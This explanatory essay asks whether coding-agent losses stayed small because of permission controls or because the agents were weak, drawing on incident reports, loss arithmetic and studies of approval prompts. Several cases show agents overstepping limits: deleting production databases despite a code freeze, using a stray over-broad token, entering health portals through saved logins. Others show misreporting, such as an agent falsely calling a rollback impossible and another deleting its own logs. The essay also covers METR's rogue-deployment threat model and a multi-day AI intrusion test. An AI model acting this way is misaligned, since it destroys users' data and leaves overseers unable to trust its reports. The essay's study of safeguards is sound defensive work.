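# Why coding-agent mishaps have stayed small: permission controls or weak agents

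## The two explanations and how an agent's error becomes a loss

A coding agent is a program in which a language model writes code, runs commands and acts on the results with little step-by-step direction. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are widely used examples. A developer types a request, say to fix a failing test, and the agent reads the project's files, edits some of them, runs the test, reads the error message and tries again. A long session can involve hundreds of commands. Many of these agents work on the developer's machine with the developer's access rights, so they can usually delete anything the developer can.

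Coding agents quickly became common. In JetBrains' survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, *AI Coding Agents* (2026), 90% used an agent at work at least weekly in May to July 2026, and 68% used one daily. JetBrains sells such tools itself. OpenAI counted more than 5 million weekly users for Codex alone, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026).

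Coding agents have caused mishaps as their use has spread. In July 2025, an agent on the app-building platform Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when the team has agreed to change nothing. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) filtered 16,586 problem reports about coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures in everyday work, 170 of which involved data loss. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gathered 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents across many kinds of AI agents, and coding agents are the largest group, with 67.

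The known losses, though, have mostly been small. The harm stayed with one person or organisation and came to a limited sum of money, and the lost data was often recovered. Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of their 547 failures high or critical, but their examples of critical failures are 3,000 deleted lines of working code and $2,400 of wasted cloud spending.

Data recovery is the least certain part of this description. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could judge recoverability, 31% were easy to undo, 29% took a lot of work and 40% were irreversible, including leaked credentials. A sample of complaints probably overstates the irreversible share, since a developer who quickly restores a file has little reason to post about it. But some losses are permanent. In October 2026 an agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted the finished edit of a Swedish television season,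 and the backup system had failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The editors had to cut the season again from the raw footage. TV4, which commissioned the show, blamed "the human factor" and not AI.

### Gating or weakness

Permission gating means all the limits that stand between an agent and the things it could damage. An approval prompt makes the agent wait until a person allows an action. By default, Claude Code shows one before it runs a command or changes a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. An approval classifier is a second model that allows or blocks each action in the person's place. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses the agent can touch, whether or not anyone is watching. A scoped credential is a key or login that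 works only for named resources and operations, such as a key that can read the sales table but not delete it.

Recovery is separate from these limits. It means restoring lost data from backups, snapshots or version history after the limits have failed.

According to the gating explanation, agents could have done much more damage, but the limits stopped them. This is false if agents doing the same sort of work without the limits do no more harm. According to the weakness explanation, agents could not have done large damage even without any limits, because they lacked the skill to carry a harmful course of action through. One large loss from an agent's own sustained effort would be strong evidence against this explanation.

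Suppose someone lifts the limits and changes nothing else. Developers partly do this every day when they run agents in a skip-permissions mode, which turns off the approval prompts. If gating explains the small losses, the total should jump and the worst cases should get much worse. If weakness explains them, accidents may become more frequent, since nobody is there to catch a bad command, but the worst ones should be about as bad as before. Now suppose the limits stay and the agents improve. Losses would then hold steady under the gating explanation for as long as the limits hold, but grow under the weakness explanation.

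Both explanations can be true of the same agent. If an agent is too weak to cause a large loss, removing its permission controls reveals nothing about what those controls would do for a more capable agent. A year without permission prompts or serious mishaps is therefore evidence about that year's agents, but much weaker evidence about the next year's.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, draws a similar distinction in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report assesses whether the agents that four large AI developers used internally in early 2026 could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorts the evidence into means (what harm agents could do), motive (whether they might try it) and opportunity (whether an attempt would succeed, given the safeguards). The weakness explanation is about means,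 and the gating explanation is about opportunity. METR judged that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one highly robust. Weakness was therefore still limiting that kind of harm in March 2026, though METR expected the possible robustness of rogue deployments to rise substantially within months.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy built on 695 incidents, emphasizes delegation, arguing that two equally skilled agents can fail their users in different ways if one is left to do more work before a person steps in. Its high-autonomy cases include irreversible actions and harm to people who had never used the agent. This fits the gating explanation only loosely, because the argument concerns the form that failures take and does not establish how large they would have been if the same agents had had more freedom.

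### From a wrong action to a lasting loss

Both explanations become easier to test once the path from error to loss is broken into links:

expected loss = sessions × rate of harmful attempts × share not stopped by an approver × share that reach something valuable × its value × share not recovered

A harmful attempt is any action that would do damage if it went through, whatever led the agent to it. The approver may be a person or a classifier. Whether an action reaches something valuable depends on the agent's reach, meaning everything the agent could read or change with its current access. Sandboxes and scoped credentials limit this reach. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic.

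| Link | Invented value | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 sessions |
| Rate of harmful attempts | 0.001 | 1,000 attempts |
| Share not stopped by an approver | 0.5 | 500 completed actions |
| Share that reach something valuable | 0.02 | 10 hits |
| Value of each thing hit | $50,000 | $500,000 of damage |
| Share not recovered | 0.1 | $50,000 of lasting loss |

That is five cents a session. Removing the approver raises the share not stopped from 0.5 to 1 and doubles the loss from $50,000 to $100,000. Widening the reach tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.2, instead raises the loss tenfold, to $500,000. An approver who stops half of all harmful attempts halves the loss, while one who stops 99% cuts it a hundredfold, so how much the prompts matter depends on how well people answer them. Removing the backups, so that nothing is recovered, also raises the loss to $500,000.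 Neither explanation mentions backups, but excellent backups would keep losses small even with poor gating and capable agents.

Multiplying the links together treats them as independent, but an agent's reach often covers the backups as well. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes two such cases. At DataTalks.Club an agent deleted the production database and its automated snapshots, and the data was recovered only because Amazon's support staff held another snapshot internally. At PocketOS an agent deleted a storage volume that held both the database and its backups, and the hosting provider restored the data from its own copies. The paper concludes that in both cases, and in the Replit one, the data survived thanks to "a layer the agent could not reach". If, in the invented example, a tenfold wider reach also covers many of the backups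 and raises the share not recovered from 0.1 to 0.5, the loss rises fiftyfold, to $2.5 million.

An average can also hide a rare disaster. If one hit in 10,000 cost $1 billion, it would add $100,000 to the average loss per hit, twice what all the ordinary hits contribute. At ten hits per million sessions, such a disaster would happen about once in a billion sessions. We would expect a long record of small losses before the first one, but we would see the same record if no such disaster were possible.

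Real values for the links are hard to find. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compiles 487 records of AI agent failures, attacks and demonstrated vulnerabilities. Of these, 92 are safety failures with no attacker involved, and 87 of those 92 caused someone real harm. The agent's level of tool access is unknown in all 487 records, the sources do not state whether a control worked in 390, and information on reversibility and financial loss was too thin to analyse. Organisations also seldom report controls that work. When a permission prompt stops a deletion, there is no incident to record, so a registry can show that harm occurred but not how much harm the controls prevented. Kumar and colleagues therefore decline to derive failure rates, or the effectiveness of any control, from their counts.

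### One step or many

An agent can cause some kinds of harm with a single action. In one case collected by Zhong and colleagues, an agent trying to delete a file named "~" deleted the user's entire home directory, because a bare tilde is command-line shorthand for that directory. In another, an agent wiped a whole drive because of a misplaced quotation mark. These deletions took little skill, but they required permissions that the agents had because they ran with their users' own rights.

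Kaya and colleagues produced this kind of harm in an experiment that connected small open-weight models, most with 4 to 12 billion parameters, to nine database systems and gave them routine chores with hidden hazards. On three of the systems, the models completed only 8% to 26% of the ordinary tasks, yet on one of those three, Valkey, they caused permanent loss in 57 trials. In 23 of those trials, a single command that the model meant for test data emptied the production data. The researchers note that the setup made this mistake easier because every connection opened on the production data.

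This limits how much agents' weakness can explain. When one command is enough to cause a large loss, low skill doesn't prevent it. If the loss was still small, it must be because the command could reach only so much, what it hit had little value, or what was lost could be recovered.

Some harm, by contrast, takes many steps. To break into another organisation's systems, an agent has to find a flaw, exploit it, obtain further access and keep working for hours as things go wrong. If such an operation needs 100 steps and every one must succeed, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes about 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per step it completes 37%, and at 99.9% it completes 90%. Real agents can retry failed steps, so their success rate would rise more gradually, but the weakness explanation still implies that large multi-step harm stays almost absent for a long time and then becomes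 common over a fairly short period of improvement.

By the summer of 2026 some models were well along that curve. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, IST, 2026) describes a July 2026 intrusion in which OpenAI models under test took roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Earlier models had met the same obstacle in their test environment and given up. The loss Hugging Face reported was still limited. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models, but was still checking whether partner or customer data was affected.

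### Weakness and carelessness

People use "lack of capability" to mean both carelessness, which causes harm, and weakness, which prevents harm because the agent cannot carry it through. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real incidents that might involve covert misbehaviour by AI systems, suggests that "capability limitations" may explain the database deletions better than any hidden aim. The limitations it describes, misreading an instruction and failing to foresee a consequence, are forms of carelessness. An agent can be both careless and weak, in which case it errs more often than a better agent would but does less damage with each error.

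Skilled agents can be careless too. A user at Anthropic asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on the local machine. Anthropic calls an agent overeager when it takes a step that helps with the task but that the user did not authorise. It also lists honest mistakes, such as taking a shared resource for a test one, hijacking by instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page, and a model pursuing a goal of its own. All four contribute to the rate of harmful attempts in the formula, and better programming skill would not obviously fix any of them. SABER, a benchmark that Kaya and colleagues cite, scores agents by the state in which they leave a workspace.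 Every model tested took harmful actions in more than 54% of cases, with little change between models of 9 billion and 397 billion parameters.

Better agents can therefore lead to larger or smaller losses. Suppose they make half as many harmful attempts, and their owners respond by giving them ten times the reach. The lasting loss in the invented example then rises from $50,000 to $250,000. *Scheming in the wild* expects something similar and warns against taking present harm as "a stable baseline", because severity also depends on the tasks and resources that people entrust to agents.

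## What the recorded mishaps destroyed and what limited the loss

The best-documented mishaps are deletions of production databases, which hold an organisation's live working data. The databases' owners tend to publish long accounts, and researchers have checked several of them, so we can trace what the agent was doing, what access it had, which command did the damage and how the data was recovered.

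### Deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent, which held production credentials. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* traces the accident to the use of one database for both development and the live site. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and had told the agent many times to change nothing without permission, but nothing enforced these instructions. The task seemed to need a database change, so the agent ran commands that deleted the production data, which took no unusual skill. The agent then wrote that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback worked, according to Kaya and colleagues. If Lemkin had believed the agent and rebuilt everything by hand, he would have lost much more, even though the same backups existed.

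DataTalks.Club, an online community that teaches data skills, lost its database in February 2026 while Claude Code was moving its cloud infrastructure. The agent worked with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and lists them in a "state file". The destructive step was again one standard command, "terraform destroy", which deletes whatever the state file lists. The agent ran it against an out-of-date state file and deleted the production systems, including the database and its automated snapshots. The loss lasted a day, until Amazon's support staff found a snapshot of their own.

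The agent took more initiative in the PocketOS deletion of April 2026. It was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when a credential did not match. It found a token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file. The token had far wider rights than the task needed, and the agent used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The volume held the production database and its backups. *The Nine-Second Database Deletion* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the deletion took one call to Railway's interface and nine seconds.

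PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posting as lifeof_jer, described the event in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. When he asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken. The agent evidently had access to the rules, but they did not stop it. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that three months of customer records were missing. After about 30 hours, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, restored the data from internal disaster backups that the company had not publicly advertised. Railway later changed its interface so that deletions take effect after a delay.

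Crane blamed Cursor, the model and the hosting company, while many readers blamed Crane. The French headline quotes one of them as saying, "It's entirely this guy's fault." The two sides were focusing on different causes of the same deletion. The agent searched for a credential nobody had offered it, the token allowed too much, and the backups were on the volume they were supposed to protect. Fixing any one of these would have prevented the deletion or made it easy to undo.

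A smaller case from July 2026 shows that a destructive command can look harmless. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a developer who connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and repair the database's structure. The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages database structure, to compare the structure in the project's files with the real one. To do this, Prisma needs a "shadow" database, which it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave it the live database as the shadow, so Prisma emptied it.

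Prisma reset all 22 tables, deleting nearly 130 records of software tools along with user accounts, reviews and other content. Two tables disappeared entirely because the old files Prisma was rebuilding from did not include them. The setup had no approval step, restricted role or separate test database to prevent this. Backups and copies elsewhere restored most of the information, but the developer still had to rebuild the site and refill part of the database.

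In all four cases, routine commands destroyed everything the agent's credential gave it access to, and the same commands would have worked on a database a thousand times as large. At PocketOS, the agent's skill probably made the loss worse, since a less resourceful agent might have stopped when its credential failed. The losses stayed small because each credential gave access to the data of only one small project or firm, and because someone had another copy.

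It was partly luck that another copy existed. Replit's rollback was a feature of the product, but neither DataTalks.Club nor PocketOS could have counted on its provider's private copies. Without those copies, the same agents with the same permissions would probably have caused permanent losses in both cases.

### Files, servers and bills

Nobody else is likely to have a copy of the files on a developer's machine. In July 2026, soon after OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, users reported that Codex had deleted files they had not meant to remove. The investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files in his Mac's home directory during a cleanup task, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*. He was using a high-autonomy mode in which the main agent hands work to sub-agents, and the sub-agent that ran the deletion had been assigned to review. A few days later, the software engineer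 Bruno Lemos reported that the same model had deleted his whole production database, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering on Codex, explained how it came to delete users' home directories in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. The model sometimes tried to point HOME, the variable that holds the location of a user's home directory, at a temporary folder so that it could work there and clean up afterwards. It then mistakenly deleted the real home directory. Sottiaux wrote that this happened most often when users had switched on full access and ran Codex without its sandbox or "auto review", a check of the agent's actions.

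He was describing "a handful of reports", and OpenAI called such deletions rare. Codex had millions of weekly users, so the rate was probably low, although many people who lose files never tell the vendor. The severity is easier to judge, because a home directory can hold all of someone's work and the agent could delete it with one wrong path.

Other accounts of lost files come from single users and are harder to verify. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, from September 2026, relays a Reddit post in which a developer said that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in under two minutes. The post has since disappeared. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the cause in its title. A junction is a Windows folder that links to another folder. A program that deletes a junction's contents as though it were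 an ordinary folder can erase files in a place nobody asked it to touch.

In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes asking Codex to remove unnecessary files from one project directory. The agent went on to delete about 700 GB of files across the laptop's main drive. The user noticed only when error messages about protected system files appeared. By then, only the operating system's permissions were still blocking deletions, and they protect system files better than personal ones.

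Another forum post, *Codex overwrote months of my local project work*, describes a loss that occurred even though the user had chosen a mode that was supposed to ask before unsafe actions. Codex replaced the current code with an old version from the project's repository without the user's approval. The user had no backup and found nothing useful in the version history, in the editor's local history or on the disk.

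There was probably no prompt because coding agents routinely overwrite project files. Zhong and colleagues compared the default rules of six coding agents and found that Codex, OpenCode and Cursor all allow writes inside the project without asking. A setting that confines an agent to the project does not protect unsaved or uncommitted work inside it.

Damage to a server is usually repairable, but the repair costs money. In autumn 2026 a Codex user posting as lasertiger filed a GitHub complaint titled *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*. Systemd starts and supervises the other services on most Linux machines, and containers are isolated packages in which applications run. The user was running GPT-6 Sol on a Linux machine in Amazon's cloud and put the cost at more than $10,000. A reboot takes one command, so the agent did far more than the task required.

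An agent can also waste money without destroying anything. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a Codex agent on a pre-release model turned a single request to check a user interface into 826 parallel tasks, including work on servers and login systems. The article estimates the computing bill at $78,000 and reports that there was no spending cap or alert. It also reports that the agent deleted most of its own logs, which would make the event hard to reconstruct. The sum should be treated with caution because it comes from a single report on a minor news site. If it is correct, it is the largest sum of money in these accounts, and a backup could not have recovered it.

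The table sets side by side the cases in which it is clear how the loss ended.

| Case | Task | Access | Safeguard that failed | What the agent destroyed | What ended the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Building an application | Production credentials | Code freeze and an instruction to ask first | Production database | The platform's rollback |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Moving cloud infrastructure | Production systems | Instructions to the agent | Database and automated snapshots | A snapshot held by Amazon's support staff |
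| PocketOS, April 2026 | Work on a test copy | Over-broad token from an unrelated file | Written safety rules | Database and backups on the same volume | The host's internal backups |
| Personal website, July 2026 | Reworking web pages | Live database | None in place | All 22 tables | Backups and other copies, for most of the data |
| Codex forum user | Local coding project | Project files | A mode meant to ask before unsafe actions | Months of code | Nothing, as there was no backup |

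The last column shows that the loss lasted hours or days where the owner or a provider had a second copy out of the agent's reach. The forum user had no second copy and lost the work permanently.

### Harm to outsiders

Most of these losses fell on the person or firm that had started the agent. In September 2026, though, Australia began looking into how an OpenAI agent had got into official health portals and reached statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* traces the access to a sign-in saved in the browser, which let the agent into a restricted area, and reproduces that behaviour with current models. Using a saved sign-in takes hardly any skill, because the browser is already logged in.

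In this case, someone saw information they should not have seen, and no backup can undo that. Only limiting access beforehand could have helped, for instance with a browser profile without saved logins. The severity depends on what the agent read and where it sent the information. For example, statistics about a health scheme are far less sensitive than patients' records.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, the previous December had followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. According to the report, engineers had let Kiro make the changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon replied publicly that the cause was user error, because misconfigured access controls had given the engineer involved broader permissions than expected. It said the interruption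 affected a single cost-reporting service in one region.

Both versions can be true, because the agent may have issued the deletion and a permission that should not have existed may have let it through. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in calling the agent's role incidental. But its explanation supports the case for permission controls, because it implies that a narrower credential would have prevented the interruption.

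### How often, and how bad

Individual stories show how a loss happens, but they are a poor guide to what is typical. Zhong and colleagues collected their 290 reports of file misuse between February 2024 and March 2026, 205 of them from GitHub issues, the public pages where users report software problems. They sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits with a demonstrated working attack, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. Their damage figures cover the 207 incidents and exploits, excluding reports where the relevant fact was unknown.

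Writes were the most common kind of damage, at 44%. Agents replaced source files with placeholder text, emptied files or overwrote real data with generated data. Deletions made up 39%, and leaks of secrets such as passwords made up the remaining 17%. A safeguard that checks only for delete commands would therefore miss most of the harm.

In 42% of the reports, the damage reached outside the project the agent was working on, affecting system files in 15%, the user's personal files in 14% and secrets in 13%. One agent removed all of a user's programming tools while trying to fix a missing file. Among the cases with a known outcome, 40% were irreversible, made up of 23% in which the user lost everything affected, such as personal documents with no backup, and 17% in which the user lost only part of it, often recent work not yet saved to version control.

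Users noticed the harm at once in 83% of the reports that record whether and when they noticed. In another 10% they found out later, and in the remaining 8% the affected user never knew, usually because an attacker had secretly stolen a password. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as though nothing had happened. Late discovery can make recovery harder because many backup systems keep old copies only for a limited time, and a damaged file can replace the good copy before anyone notices.

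Al Hasan and Biswas reviewed problem reports for 13 AI coding tools and models. Of their 547 confirmed failures, they graded 176 as high severity and 150 as critical. They used their own five-point scale, loosely modelled on the one security engineers use for software flaws.

| Grade | Definition | The researchers' example | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, critical | Immediate, irreversible harm | 3,000 deleted lines of working code, or $2,400 of wasted cloud spending | 150 |
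| 4, high | Severe but recoverable, with extensive manual work | A fabricated project history that hid errors | 176 |
| 3, medium | Silent deterioration | Security code switched off to get past failing tests | 221 in grades 1 to 3 |
| 2, low | Code that is harder to maintain | Unjustified restructuring | |
| 1, negligible | Trivial style problems | None given | |

In the $2,400 case, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small 35-megabyte dataset. The agent chose a database built for large companies at $375 a month, duplicated several other services and gave no warning. The developer found out six months later, when the bill arrived for something that should have cost about $30. In the other case, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code over an eight-hour session and added 555 lines that did not work. The developer counted 23 days of work as compromised.

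Both losses were serious, and each affected one user or project. The scale stops at 5, so a $2,400 bill and a $24 million outage would get the same rating. The 150 critical ratings therefore can't establish whether any loss was very large. The researchers counted financial loss in only 48 of the 547 failures and damage to a running system or development setup in 411, and a single failure could fall into several categories.

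Bug fixing and setup, where agents change things, accounted for over 65% of reported failures, and roughly two thirds of the failures in each were high or critical. More than half of the failures in documentation and optimisation fell into the three lower severity grades. That fits the idea that access determines severity. But Al Hasan and Biswas warn that they counted reported failures, not all the work agents did, so the figures do not show how dangerous each kind of task is.

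The totals from the two studies cannot be added together, because some events may appear in both. Both studies rely heavily on GitHub issues and include Claude Code, and their periods overlap. Both also miss much of what happens inside large companies. Al Hasan and Biswas note that public issues probably underrepresent corporate use and problems that a firm resolves internally. The people who post are often lone developers and founders of small firms, who have less money to lose, so the known losses may look small partly because of who reports them.

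### Reports that blame the wrong cause

The Swedish television deletion should not count as a permanent loss caused by an agent. Headlines such as the one on Tom's Hardware blamed an agent, but the broadcaster's own investigation blamed human error. A person's mistake and an agent's action can both contribute to a loss, as they did at PocketOS, but *Replication of Agentic Security Events* lists the Swedish case among those whose sources contradict the report. The case is the best support for the objection that a list of accidents proves little if the reports are unreliable.

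The same paper describes using language models to compare 253 reported incidents with the most detailed source available for each, such as a company's own account or a vendor's confirmation. Of the reports, 168 held up as recorded, 76 needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model, 7 remained unconfirmed, and 2 conflicted with their sources. Press accounts of agent incidents are thus seldom wrong about whether an agent was involved but often wrong in detail. In the PocketOS coverage, for example, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) names Anthropic as the operator of Cursor, when Anthropic had only supplied the model.

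Complaints on issue trackers need more filtering. Language models helped Al Hasan and Biswas narrow 16,586 issues to 789 candidates, and human readers then rejected 242 of those, nearly a third. The rejected issues included setup errors, ordinary bugs, and feature requests presented as safety problems. Even the confirmed set includes a near miss, in which an agent relied on an outdated notes file and proposed replacing a working login system.

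The record can also understate losses, since a company that suffered a far larger one might settle the matter privately. The television story seems to have been the most prominent new loss that the press attributed to a coding agent's own mistake in October and November 2026. Without it, those two months add nothing larger than the cases above. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was a more ambitious operation, but it grew out of a laboratory test of what models could do, not everyday coding work.

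## Approval prompts and automatic approvers

Approval prompts are the limit that developers notice most, because they interrupt the work. In the formula for expected loss, they lower the share of harmful attempts that go through, but only to the extent that people refuse them.

### From a proposed action to a decision

The language model in a coding agent can change files only by proposing actions, such as shell commands, which the program around it, called the harness, carries out. The harness first checks each action against a list of rules. In Claude Code, a deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule forces an approval prompt, and an allow rule lets the action run without one. If no rule applies, the outcome depends on the session's permission mode. In manual mode, only reading goes ahead without a prompt, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

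Zhong and colleagues counted about 150 default rules for shell commands in Claude Code, 120 in Codex, 10 in OpenCode and none in Cursor. Two developers using different agents may therefore see prompts for quite different commands, even if both have approvals switched on.

When a prompt appears, the person can usually approve the action once, refuse it, or approve it and tell the agent not to ask again. The prompt often gives them little information for that decision. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most prompts in commercial systems show only the raw command on a single line. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file, and the prompt displayed a chain of shell commands containing a check, an error message, the edit and a search. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. A request to run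 a project's setup script looks routine, but the prompt does not show what the script does.

The same Codex prompt included an option to stop asking about the editing command. Choosing it creates a rule that records the command but not the person's reason for approving it, so approving one harmless edit this way can also allow later edits that the person would have refused. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* concludes that such options reduce interruptions but silently widen what the user trusts.

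Many developers have greatly expanded the set of commands that agents can run without approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad. For these users, a harmful command can run without anyone seeing it first, even though the prompts are nominally on.

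### What a 93% acceptance rate shows

When Anthropic described how it had built an automatic alternative to permission prompts, it reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of the prompts. By August 2026 its figure was 97%, which it takes as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

They may well do so, but an acceptance rate can't show it, because dangerous actions are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 prompts are for dangerous actions, and users accept 9,300 prompts and refuse 700. Three very different approvers would produce that result.

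| Approver | Dangerous actions refused | Harmless actions refused | Dangerous actions accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every dangerous action | 10 | 690 | 0 | 93% |
| Refuses 7% of prompts at random | About 1 | About 699 | About 9 | 93% |
| Catches no dangerous action | 0 | 700 | 10 | 93% |

People sometimes refuse harmless actions, for instance because the agent has picked a clumsy approach. An approver who refused only the 10 dangerous actions would accept 99.9% of prompts, more than real users do. The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% could mean that users have become more careless, or that agents now propose fewer actions worth refusing.

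Anthropic supports its reading by pointing out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which it takes as evidence that they are willing to push back when they pay attention. But a plan contains far more to disagree with than a command that runs the tests, so we would expect people to reject plans more often than commands even if they read everything.

### How often people catch a dangerous action

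A better measure is the share of dangerous actions that people refuse, and finding it requires an experiment in which the researchers know which prompt is dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

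Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention as prompts accumulate.

Developers whose own databases are at stake might read more closely than the testers, who had nothing to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published to justify replacing the prompts with its own classifier. But even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would miss more than half.

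People did much better in another experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action let through 96 of the 238 overreaching actions, or 40%. Some of these were serious. For example, 12 of the 34 approved permanently deleting an old work timesheet, which the task did not call for.

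Yan also tested rules that people write in advance. Another 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They picked "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the overreaching actions that came up. The rules offered no extra protection because most of them sent the decision back to a prompt.

Different conditions in the two experiments probably explain much of the gap between catching 14% and 60%. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, each in plain language, and more than a third of the actions should have been refused. Coding looks more like Anthropic's experiment, with many prompts, raw commands and long stretches when nothing is wrong.

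Developers' own accounts are more favourable. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee explained the appeal of blanket approval by saying that otherwise "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

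However, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If they do, prompts catch the worst actions at a higher rate than average. But most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved commands that were plainly dangerous.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed developers about both code review and action approval so that they could compare the two habits in each person. They recruited for five weeks in August and September 2026, first through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and then through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies.

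The survey paid $6 and drew many unreliable answers. Of 583 submissions, the researchers dropped 122 for reasons such as failed attention checks, duplicate answers and, in five cases, respondents who identified themselves as bots or language models. They dropped another 251 because the respondents had finished in under 13 minutes, and 7 more after reading suspicious answers by hand, including one that began "A strong survey response would be:". The remaining 203 developers are not a representative sample, and the 13-minute cutoff may have removed some honest people who answer fast. But the result on careful reviewers held when the researchers analysed the two recruitment channels separately.

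Among the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61%) often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Among the others the share was 67%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The share of people who often approved an action without close review was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest for access to the internet, external services and connected tools, at 36%.

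Approving something without close review is not always a mistake, since a developer may have seen the same harmless command a hundred times. The survey also did not ask about allow rules, which spare some people the prompts altogether. The 61% therefore measures a habit, not a failure rate. It still undercuts the idea that conscientious developers will be careful at the prompt. They can reread code during a review, but at a prompt they have to predict, in the middle of other work, what a command will do. However, developers who inspected their agents' changes line by line were more careful with four types of action, including destructive commands.

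Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. In the survey, 147 developers had heard of at least one security or privacy incident, or worrying practice, involving agents. Of these, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who had heard of none. Heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also approve more freely. But even after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, the odds of approving without close review were 2.76 times as high among those who had heard of an incident or worrying practice (95% interval about 1.3 to 5.8).

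A survey at one point in time can't show which came first. Developers who approve freely may run into more trouble. Or reading about many small accidents may make people less worried, in which case small past losses would be making the prompts less effective.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

In auto mode, a classifier decides whether to approve Claude Code's actions. Claude Code asked a person by default until August 2026, when auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. Anthropic's documentation now lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

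Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. Tier 1 contains actions that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, and actions that the user's own narrow allow rules permit. These run at once. Auto mode suspends the user's very broad allow rules because they would let the riskiest commands bypass the classifier. Tier 2 contains edits to files inside the project, which also run without a check because the user can review them in version control. Tier 3 contains everything else, including shell commands, web requests, external tools, new sub-agents and changes to files outside the project. These actions go to the classifier.

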